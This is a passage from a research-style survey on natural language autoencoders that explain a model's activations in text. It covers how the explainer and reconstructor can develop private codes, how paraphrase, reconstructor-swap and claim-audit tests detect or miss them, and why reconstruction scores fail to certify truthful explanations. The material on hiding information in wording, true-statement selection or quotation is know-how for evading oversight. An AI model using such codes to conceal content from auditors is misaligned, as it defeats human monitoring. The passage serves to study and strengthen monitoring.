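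One bit is also much easier to hide than a password. Theorem 2 guarantees that a fully recoverable one-bit concept will leak only if less than one bit of freedom remains. A free choice between two phrasings is already one bit, and even a strict template might allow that. A real model could also use something other than phrasing as the key, such as the topic words that the template leaves open. Narrowing the inputs may still expose the concept in such cases, since a leak can occur even when the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

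### Labeling with one template at a time

Labelers usually read varied excerpts, which helps them find a feature's separate meanings. But a partner feature can also vary across those excerpts, which can cancel the evidence for a meaning the two features carry together. An inspector could add batches of excerpts that each follow a single template and have the labeler describe each batch separately.

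If the past-tense feature were weak in every reference letter in a batch, the employment feature would be strong on every misleading letter and weak on every honest one. With 20 letters, an unrelated feature would match this pattern by chance only about once in a million tries. In a batch where the past-tense feature was strong, the pattern would reverse, so a labeler that merged the two batches would again find nothing. A reversal between batches would suggest that the employment feature's meaning depends on a second feature, which the inspector could look for among those that differ between the two templates.

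Some of these leads would be false. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found that the set of active features did not change in line with the meaning people would see. A feature could therefore behave differently under two templates even if the model hides nothing. Very narrow templates would produce more false leads, because many ordinary features will track the only thing that varies.

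The inspector also has to decide what to vary in each template. If the letters in every batch are all honest and differ only in names and job titles, the labels will still omit deception, no matter how many batches the labeler reads.

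## Private codes between an explainer and the model that scores it

A labeler that describes features one at a time will miss a meaning that two of them carry together. A natural language autoencoder can avoid this problem because its verbalizer describes the whole activation in a few short passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who published the method in May 2026, note that it may read information that sparse autoencoders and linear probes miss. But the verbalizer trains together with the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the text, and the two can develop a private code, in which the reconstructor relies on wording whose plain meaning is false or empty.

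### How the two models train

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt for an explanation, with the activation in place of the numbers that normally represent one of the prompt's tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation on the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

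Training tries to make the average squared error of this guess as small as possible:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the verbalizer's text and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's guess. The fraction of variance explained compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation, *m*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

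If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the pair reduces it to 0.15, the pair explains 0.7 of the variance.

The first stage of training is supervised. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes the information a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the subject's activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

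The second stage uses reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations, so each model adapts to the other. The pairs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models ended with scores of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount.

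### Why the loss allows any code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. A short argument shows why. Take a pair that describes activations in honest English, and choose any rule σ that exchanges texts one for one, such as swapping "contract" and "recipe" wherever they occur. Now build a second pair whose verbalizer applies the rule before it outputs an explanation, and whose reconstructor undoes the rule before it reads one. The second pair's guess is:

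*R*(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = *R*(*z*)

The second explainer and scorer produce the same guess as the first pair for every activation, so their loss is the same. They explain just as much variance even though the explainer labels every contract a recipe. Other rules would turn the text into gibberish without lowering the score.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it. Reconstruction requires a text that identifies the activation, which a text can do without describing it. Similarly, a librarian can use a shelf mark to find the exact book, even though the mark contains no information about the plot.

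The loss can even favor unreadable text, because readable prose uses little of the information capacity of its tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry up to about 17 bits, so a 150-token explanation could carry about 2,600. English carries far less, since grammar and meaning rule out nearly all token sequences.

To illustrate what extra bits are worth, suppose activations vary equally and independently in 100 directions, each following a bell curve. The fewest bits that can explain a fraction *F* of the variance is then:

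50 × log₂(1/(1 − *F*))

That comes to 87 bits for a score of 0.7 and 116 bits for 0.8. A code that hid 29 bits in the explanation, about one bit for every five tokens, could raise the score from 0.7 to 0.8. Reaching 0.9 would take another 50 bits. Once the verbalizer has described everything that is easy to put into words, a code may be one of the few ways left to improve the score.

### Maps that hid photographs

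Networks have previously hidden data to satisfy a reconstruction goal. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied a system that translates between aerial photographs and maps, trained on about 1,000 of each. One network turned a photograph into a map, a second turned the map back into a photograph, and training rewarded them for recovering the original.

The photographs recovered from the maps were nearly identical to the originals, even though a map leaves out the color of roofs and the position of trees. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although that part of the map looked solid gray.

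The first network had added a faint, fine-grained pattern to the map, and the second had learned to reconstruct the photograph from it. When Chu and colleagues added random noise too faint to see, about 3 brightness levels out of 256, the recovered photograph changed almost as much as noise of any strength could change it. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied slowly across the image had little effect, so most of the information about the photograph was in the fine pattern and not in the visible map.

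The second network also got better at reading hidden signals during training. Chu and colleagues could make it produce a photograph of their choice by slightly altering almost any map, and the alteration it needed became smaller over time. They traced the problem to the fact that photographs contain more information than maps, while the training goal required all of that information to survive conversion to a map.

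An activation similarly contains more than a short explanation can easily express. In CycleGAN, another network checked that the maps looked real, but it didn't detect the hidden code. JPEG compression was better at stopping the code because it altered the message, as censors did when they deleted sentences from wartime letters.

### What keeps the explanations readable

Šekrst and Geld credit two additions to the training, rather than the loss, with keeping the text readable. The first is the supervised start, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added because the text in some early runs without it degenerated into garble even as the fraction of variance explained went up. The second is a penalty during reinforcement learning, proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's next-token distribution and that of its starting version.

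The penalty discourages codes but doesn't rule them out. Suppose that, for some activation, the starting verbalizer is equally likely to write "formal notice of employment" and "formal employment notice". If a code now determines the choice, the divergence is 1 bit, or 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units that training software normally uses. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) multiplies the divergence by 0.01, so the penalty for this code would be about 0.007. The paper's training method also rescales the rewards for each activation's explanations by their spread. If the penalty is applied after that step, the code's benefit outweighs the penalty once it improves the reward by more than 0.007 standard deviations.

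A person reading the explanations would probably not notice this code, because if half of the texts are misleading, both phrases still appear equally often. The penalty detects the code only because it compares what the two versions of the verbalizer would write for the same activation.

Unlike a fixed subject's activations, explanations also have the innocent variation that Hopper and colleagues' theorem requires. The verbalizer picks its words partly at random, so one activation can have many innocent explanations.

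As a pair trains longer, its score can keep rising while its explanations become less useful to readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality fell steadily during training. Bazzani and Mossing, who trained pairs for Qwen3-8B, found that all their measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing the historical period of a book and the technique the subject used to solve a mathematics problem. One possible reason, they suggest, is that training replaces information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor. That could happen without any code, for instance if the text covered different facts.

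Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen their pairs develop steganography when training begins with a supervised stage, but they think enough optimization would probably produce it.

### Rewriting the explanations

If a reconstructor relies on exact wording, it should do much worse when someone rewrites the explanation without changing its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

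Rewriting the explanation to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims, also did substantial damage, and so did cutting it to two or three sentences. The damage may have grown late in training. Both changes discard information, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't regard the result as clear evidence of steganography. The result doesn't count against steganography either, because a code could plausibly be hidden in contradictory claims that help the reconstructor.

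*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a similar test on a publicly released pair for Qwen2.5-7B. The score in this table is 0 if the reconstruction is no closer to the right activation than to a wrong one, and 1 if it is perfect.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
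| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask the words that carry content | 0.04 | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently depends on the meaning of the content words. If the explanations had carried a code in their choice of synonyms, or in small words such as "the", the second, third and fourth rows would show large losses.

These tests could still miss a small code. Suppose that whether a text is misleading accounts for 0.5 percent of the variance in the activations, and that the explanation conveys it only through word order. A paraphrase that destroyed the code would lower the fraction of variance explained from, say, 0.750 to 0.745. Ordinary paraphrasing seems to lower it by more than that even without a code. The results therefore make it unlikely that exact wording contributes much to the score, but they are weak evidence about whether a code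 conveys a single rare concept. An inspector who suspects deception could do better by checking whether the rebuilt activations still separate honest texts from misleading ones after the paraphrase.

### Private codes in invented stories

The clearest evidence that codes arise comes from experiments where the true content of every activation is known. In July 2026 Dingeto reported training small subject models on 120,000 stories made from a template, each with a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Each activation came from a point after the first three facts and before the last two, so it couldn't contain the activity or the ending.

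The verbalizer first learned from complete descriptions of the stories, then trained with a reconstructor to improve the reconstruction score. To see which statements the reconstructor relied on, Dingeto changed one stated fact at a time and measured how much the score fell. If changing a false statement makes the reconstruction worse, the statement carries information beyond its plain meaning.

One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. In the explanation, Mia was at a market with a mirror and would paint and then find a shell, yet the explanation still scored 0.94.

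| Stated fact | True? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Paint | No | 0.14 |
| Shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false words and barely used the one true fact. It relied most on "paint", although the story had not yet reached the activity and the activation could not have contained it. The word carried some other information about the activation.

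Codes like this appeared in all five standard training runs, three with these stories and two with stories set in a marketplace. The supervised start taught the verbalizer to write well-formed sentences about stories, but it did not prevent the codes. The sentences stayed well formed even after some of their words took on a private use.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the pair's explanations. The share of cases in which reconstruction depended on the coded wording fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. Reconstruction still depended on the true statements, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at reading, and the convention was specific to the pair that had trained together. The results were the same to within about 0.05 when Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor on sentences with a different structure and order, which shared only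 the words for the facts.

The design of the stories probably encouraged codes. The verbalizer had learned to name an activity and an ending every time, even though it had no way to determine either. With eight possible activities and eight possible endings, these two choices could carry 6 bits of coded information in each explanation. Using them for a code would earn more reward than guessing at random. Explanations of real models don't have a fixed set of details to supply, but they do contain many invented details, which could carry a code in a similar way.

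Whether a code forms also seems to depend on how easily the verbalizer can read the true content. Dingeto trained other subject models with an extra goal that kept chosen facts easy to decode from the activation. New pairs trained on these subjects stated those facts correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs produced a code. In the single case tested, keeping just one of the three facts easy to decode was enough to prevent codes, but Dingeto did not establish why.

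A test on Pythia-160M, which was trained on ordinary text, gave a more ambiguous result. The reconstructor depended on 48 percent of the words that the verbalizer said were in the text, but only 6 percent of them were there. This resembles a code, but the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer. Without swapping in another reconstructor, we can't tell whether the convention is private or whether any competent reconstructor would have used the same false words.

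### Starting from false statements

The supervised start uses Claude's guesses about what the subject model represents internally. In August 2026, researchers tested how much the truth of those guesses matters. They used Anthropic's released code to train two pairs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the guesses. Claude wrote its usual summaries for one pair and statements that were related to each text but false for the other. A judge model then checked the claims in 1,000 explanations from each pair, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

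| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after supervised start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after supervised start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The pair that started from false statements almost caught up in reconstruction, though its explanations stayed almost entirely false. This is close to the result expected from the argument about swapping "contract" and "recipe". The penalty for drifting from the starting version doesn't help, because it keeps a verbalizer equally close to its starting statements whether they are true or false.

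The result doesn't prove that the false claims worked as a code. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it was trying to make false claims, and that word may account for much of the result. In a separate run, the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each starting summary, which describes the last token, and the pair still explained 0.67 of the variance. Earlier work also found that deleting the other paragraphs from an explanation barely affected reconstruction.

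The false claims might also vary with the text in a regular way. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about contracts and another about recipes, the reconstructor can learn which falsehood goes with which kind of text. The pair would then share a private code that came from Claude's habits.

Two related experiments give this second explanation some support. In the first, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary. Reinforcement learning removed it from all the explanations within 100 of about 780 rounds. In the second, Claude wove a love of Carthage into the summaries, and only 9 percent of explanations mentioned the city after 100 rounds and 0.6 percent after 200. The explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help the reconstructor took space from words that could. False claims that lasted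 through all of training may therefore have been useful to it. But dropping a fixed sentence is easier than replacing false claims with true ones, so the survival of false claims is only weak evidence that they were useful.

An independent reconstructor trained on true summaries would help decide between the explanations. It should do nearly as well as the original reconstructor if the quoted words carry the information, and much worse if the false claims carry it.

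### An outside author's English

Denamganaï (October 2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, expected to find a private dialect but mostly did not. The study used 60 real conversations and a released explainer and scorer for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that had not trained with either one rewrote each explanation without changing its meaning. Denamganaï then measured how far the rewrite moved the reconstruction, as a share of the distance between the original reconstruction and one made from a different conversation's explanation.

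The median rewrite lost only 2.1 percent of that distance, while shuffling the words of the original explanation lost 15.2 percent. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares involves word order more than word choice. But word order matters in ordinary English too, so the loss from shuffling doesn't require a private convention.

Two results leave open the possibility of a small private code. The outside rewrites did about 7 percentage points more damage than equally large changes made with the verbalizer's own next-best words, a difference with a 4 percent probability of arising by chance. And one rewrite in twenty lowered the score by more than a quarter of the gap between the original explanation and another conversation's explanation, even though a judge model had found no change in meaning. Readers can't tell from the text which rewrites will do this. The judge may have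 missed changes of meaning in some of them, or the verbalizer and the model that scores it may attach private importance to certain words.

The study covers one pair and one random seed. The rewriting model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model the pair was built from, so a convention all three inherited from their original training could have survived the rewrite.

### Why the findings differ

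The invented stories were a favorable setting for codes because the subject models were small, their activations encoded some of the facts only weakly, and each explanation had a few words with a fixed number of alternatives. In a released pair for a large model, both halves start out already well trained on English. An honest description already raises the score a great deal, and the reconstructor would have to unlearn what "market" means before it could use the word for something else. The supervised start and the penalty make that even less likely. The experiment with false statements is an exception, but it is consistent with this account because its supervised start taught the reconstructor to connect activations with false descriptions.

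The methods also differ. The reassuring results on released pairs come from rewriting the explanation, while Dingeto found the codes in the stories by comparing statements with the truth and replacing the reconstructor. A pair that passes the first kind of test could still fail the second. On the evidence so far, released pairs are unlikely to rely heavily on exact wording, but they could still rely on false or irrelevant meanings.

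### Codes that survive a paraphrase

Suppose an explainer and its reconstructor have learned to use recipes as a code for contracts. An inspector rewrites "a recipe with precise steps" as "exact cooking instructions". The reconstructor probably still rebuilds the activation for a contract, because a language model represents the two phrases in similar ways. Translating the explanation into French or shuffling its bullet points changes little for the same reason. The meaning carries the code, so a more faithful paraphrase preserves the code more reliably.

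A code of this kind can also consist entirely of true statements. If there are ten true things to say about an activation and room for four, the verbalizer can choose among 210 combinations, which is enough to encode 7.7 bits. It might mention the notice period when an employment contract is honest and the monthly salary when it is misleading. The statements would stay true in any paraphrase, and comparing them with the source text would reveal no errors. An independent reconstructor would be a better test, since it would treat the salary as a salary and rebuild the activations for misleading contracts less accurately.

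An explainer can also pass on content that a reader can't use by quoting the source text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbalizer that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. On average, its explanations repeated runs of 11.2 tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The reconstructor derives from the subject, so it can process the quoted words much as the subject did and arrive at a similar activation. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no explanation explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full verbalizer-reconstructor pair. A person who reads the quotation learns which words the subject received but not what it inferred from them.

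In effect, the reconstructor's copy of the subject's layers serves as a key that the human reader lacks. Bazzani and Mossing found no sign in their evaluations that this was yet a major problem. Long contexts also limit the problem because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, an explanation of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer context in full.

Replacing the reconstructor has limits too, because the new one must be unable to use the code. If it trains on the same false summaries, it may learn the same connection between contracts and recipes. If it comes from the same original model as the verbalizer, the two may already share associations that a person doesn't. A reconstructor built from a very different model avoids this but may perform worse even on explanations that contain no code, which would look like evidence of a code. Dingeto could rule this out by showing that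 the new reconstructor still relied on the true statements, but someone inspecting a real model has no complete list of true statements to use for this check.

Rewarding the verbalizer for true claims would discourage some of these codes. Bazzani and Mossing added such a reward for a final 50 rounds of training, with a judge model comparing each explanation with the source text and with likely continuations. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they instead penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. In the final-stage version, claims about the subject's inner state did not affect the reward because the judge could not check them. The verbalizer could therefore use those claims to carry a code without losing reward, and they are the claims an auditor most needs to read literally.

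## What a good reconstruction score does and does not certify

A verbalizer and reconstructor that share no private code can still score well while leaving out what an inspector is looking for. The fraction of variance explained is an average over every direction and many texts, so it can be high even when the verbalizer omits some concepts or makes false statements.

### A small direction can matter a lot

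Suppose the subject records whether a text is misleading along a single direction, which holds 0.1 percent of the variance in its activations and varies independently of the rest. If the explanation omits this, the reconstructor can do no better than guess the direction's average value, and the score falls by:

variance along the direction / total variance = 0.001

The drop in the reconstruction score is the same whether the direction has no effect on the subject's answers or determines all of them, because the formula doesn't account for what later layers do with the activation. Those layers can multiply a small component by large weights, so a direction that barely changes the score can still have a large effect on the answers.

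A reconstruction score of 0.7 leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, which is enough for 300 directions that hold 0.1 percent each. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so the average direction holds about 0.028 percent of the variance, less than a third of what each of those 300 would hold.

### What fits into 150 tokens

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, helps to show which directions a short text will cover. The earlier calculation used it to find that 100 equal, independent directions needed 87 bits for a score of 0.7. The bits needed grow in proportion to the number of directions, so 3,584 directions would need about 3,100 bits. A text of 150 tokens carries at most about 2,600 bits, which would limit the score to 0.63. At an assumed 4 bits per token for readable prose, the limit would be about 0.21.

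Real pairs do better than this. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), the study that compared true and false starting summaries, limited explanations to 150 tokens and still reached 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B. The variance in real activations must therefore be concentrated in relatively few directions or in recurring patterns that take few words to describe, and the text describes this concentrated part.

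When directions differ in strength, the most efficient code ignores the weak ones completely at low scores. Suppose 100 strong directions hold 0.9 percent of the variance each, and 100 weak ones hold 0.1 percent each. An ideal code reaches a score of 0.7 with about 108 bits and uses them all on the strong directions. One bit removes three quarters of the remaining error in a direction, so it reduces the total error most where the remaining error is largest. The weak directions become worth describing only at a score of 0.8, when the remaining error in each strong direction has fallen to 0.1 percent of the variance.

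If one of the weak directions encoded whether the text was misleading, an ideal explainer with a score of 0.7 would never mention it, even though nothing in training favored hiding it. A real verbalizer is less efficient and keeps some habits from the summaries it started with, so it might mention deception anyway, although doing so would add almost nothing to its reward.

### Information that leaves the average unchanged

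Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, describe another kind of information that earns no reward. The reconstructor has to make a single guess, and its best guess points toward the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. If activations and guesses all have length 1, the lowest possible average error is:

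2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

Here *μ*(*z*) is the average activation among those that fit the explanation *z*. An explanation that rules out possibilities without changing this average doesn't improve the best possible score. For example, suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows it to east or west rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two still average to zero, so the error stays at 2.

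Lek and colleagues propose giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and having it use the explanation to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy points northeast and the explanation says the original points either east or west, the reconstructor can infer that it points east. On three open models, pairs trained this way kept much of the gain in usefulness from ordinary training, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims. The new reward still favors whatever helps predict the activation, so it can also reward false wording.

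### Identification and discrimination

Denamganaï distinguishes identifying an activation (picking it out from other activations) from discriminating between a true and a false account of the same activation. Training rewards only identification, because the loss compares one reconstruction with one activation and doesn't test whether the explanation rules out a rival account. An inspector needs discrimination. For example, someone who reads that the subject is writing a reference letter usually already knows which letter it is and wants to know whether it is honest.

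Denamganaï tested both abilities on a released pair for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each candidate explanation, and the explanation that produced the closer match to the real activation was selected. The identification test compared the explanation of each of 40 conversations with explanations of eight others, and the conversation's own explanation produced the closer match in all 320 comparisons.

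For the discrimination test, a separate model rewrote each explanation to make one claim false, changing almost nothing else. In one case, it only changed "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model then removed rewrites that didn't meaningfully change the explanation, which left 35 conversations. On average, the original explanation scored higher than its altered versions 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval, from 47.1 to 72.8, includes the 50 percent expected by chance. Word swaps that didn't deliberately falsify a claim gave results between 48 and 51 percent, so the score may respond weakly to whether an explanation is true.

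The geometry explains why the response is so weak. The rebuilt activation normally points about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one token turned it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For angles this small, Pythagoras's theorem gives a new error of roughly:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false rival explanations raised the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true raised it by 1.78 degrees, and an explanation of a different conversation raised it by 23.86 degrees.

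Denamganaï considers the result an upper limit on what a human could learn from the explanation, since the test uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees. Private conventions probably didn't cause the failure, because outside rewrites did little damage. But distance is a crude way to compare accounts, and a reader trained to notice small differences might do better. The false claims also concerned only the conversation's contents, and nobody has run the same test on claims about the subject's intentions.

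### How often the claims are false

Lek and colleagues measured the accuracy and usefulness of explanations from four pairs that Anthropic released. One judge model compared each claim with the source text. Another was given only the explanation and had to answer questions about the text and pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

| Subject | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly |
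|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

An explanation can be mostly false but still useful because its errors tend to be close to the truth. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it called him Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell.

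These rates overstate the problem in one respect. A claim counts as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. A correct report that the subject suspects a lie could therefore count as an error, whereas invented names and quotations are real errors.

Claims did not become more accurate as the reconstruction score rose. Lek and colleagues trained new pairs for three models and found that an index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the score (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude models.

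The explanations did become more specific during training. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. At the start of reinforcement learning, a reader model typically gave the right answer 1.8 to 3 times as much probability when it saw the correct explanation as when it saw the other text's. Within a few hundred rounds, the ratio rose to between 3.3 and 11.

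The high error rates also complicate the discrimination test, because Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true. If most claims in explanations of Qwen2.5-7B are unsupported, many of the rivals probably replaced one false claim with another, which would give the original no advantage in reconstruction. The 60.2 percent figure may therefore understate how well a true explanation would do.

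### An audit of 1,517 claims

Dingeto avoided this assumption by testing whether each claim, true or false, affected the reconstruction. The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from a released pair's explanations of web text. As in the test on the invented stories, Dingeto changed one claim at a time and counted it as used if the reconstruction score fell by more than a set threshold. Before any changes, the explanations scored 0.84 on average.

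| Required fall in score | Claims the reconstruction depended on |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

The true share is probably higher because reconstruction is an insensitive test. In a related check, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the middle figure would rise from 2.1 to 7.5 percent, which is still low.

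Much of the missing detail did not seem to be in the activation. Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts about 6 percent of the time and the general topic about 18 percent of the time, after correction for chance. Dingeto also took 316 false claims for which the right answer was a single token and applied the subject model's output layer to the activation that the verbalizer had read. The right token was among the 50 most likely in only 0.6 percent of cases, compared with 10.1 percent at a later layer.

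So the verbalizer often had no access to the facts and made up plausible ones. The subject may still have had access to them, since it can attend to earlier tokens. Denamganaï notes that content can influence later behavior this way without passing through the one activation the verbalizer reads. An explanation that omits deception is therefore weak evidence that the subject isn't representing deception somewhere else.

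Dingeto also tried to make the claims more reliable. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction raised the reward but did not improve the audit results. Generating five explanations and having a judge choose the most truthful lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7 to 68.8 percent.

### Themes and details

The audit suggests that general subject matter accounts for most of the score. Explanations are also more accurate about themes than about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this for Claude Opus 4.6, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the text supported 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

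Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighboring tokens, because those claims are more often true. This works well if deception is the theme of a whole passage. But if the subject model represents deception only briefly, the explanation may mention it once, among many invented details. If that mention were as reliable as the other details, it would be wrong about three times in four, and a sensible reader would disregard it.

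The score responds slightly to whether claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, though the effect was too noisy for checking individual claims. Removing a false claim related to the text also did more damage than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern is expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the activation's content, since true claims are usually the closest.

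All of the deleted claims were about the input. Šekrst and Geld are more concerned about claims about the role a state plays in the model. In their invented example, the first half of an explanation links a state to words of apology and regret, and the second half describes it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, someone could replace the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

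### Editing an explanation to steer the subject

Editing an explanation and testing the effect on the model gives better evidence that the words mean what they appear to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the explanation of its activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added a scaled version of the difference between the two to the model's activation at that token. When the scaling was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half of the attempts produced the intended new rhyme.

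The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The subject's instructions promised a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and the subject nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference made odd answers much more common. Random steering of the same kind had less effect. But the original behavior was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

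These results show that the reconstructor connects words with directions the subject uses, which a high score alone doesn't establish. Šekrst and Geld accept the causal link but doubt that it reveals a belief, since the push may affect the subject in much the same way as a written statement that even numbers bring a penalty.

Steering also can't reveal what an explanation leaves out. If the explanation of a misleading job advertisement never mentions deception, an inspector could add the word and steer with the difference between the two reconstructions. A change in the subject's writing would show that the reconstructor can produce a direction for deception, but that direction may not have been active originally.

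### Recovering more detail

Different training can recover some of the missing detail. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write out the source text from the activation of its last token. They then rewarded versions that preserved names and numbers and that let another model answer questions about the text. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, their best results were 0.625 for questions about the gist and 0.624 for those about details, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest earlier method they tested scored 0.454 on gist and 0.531 on details.

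Zhao and colleagues compared their method with other verbalizers but not with natural language autoencoders. They may have recovered details that Dingeto's probes mostly could not because their texts were at most 64 tokens long, and a single activation probably retains more of a short text than of a long one. A drawback of the extra training was that 28 to 37 percent of the outputs from these best versions were highly repetitive. The rewards also concern only the words of the input, which an inspector can usually read directly, so the verbalizer is not rewarded for reporting what the subject concluded from them.

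## Measuring hidden content by who can use it

Classical steganalysis needs innocent messages for comparison, which nobody has for a model's features or written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing readers instead of messages. If a message hides something useful, a reader who knows the code should make better decisions after seeing the message than an equally able reader who doesn't know the code.

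### Information that a particular reader can use

Mutual information doesn't depend on who is reading. Intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an ordinary reader learns nothing from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account.

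They represent a reader by a set *V* of predictors, the ones the reader is able to compute. A predictor assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown *Y*, with or without seeing a signal *X*. If it gives the right answer a probability *p*, its loss is log₂(1/*p*). The *V*-entropy is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can achieve, and usable information is the amount by which seeing the signal lowers it:

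*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

The set must include predictors that ignore the signal, so seeing the signal can never make a reader do worse on average. If the set contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

In the earlier example of reference letters, the strengths of two features provide 1 bit about whether a letter misleads, but only in combination. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted strengths, can do no better than give even odds for every letter, so its usable information is zero. A probe with two extra neurons can use the whole bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations in general.

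Processing a signal can't increase its mutual information with anything, but it can increase usable information, as decryption does. A layer that combines the two strengths into one direction makes the bit available to a linear probe. Explanations can have a similar effect. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, the model was more accurate reading explanations of its own activations than reading the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so how much an explanation adds depends on the reader.

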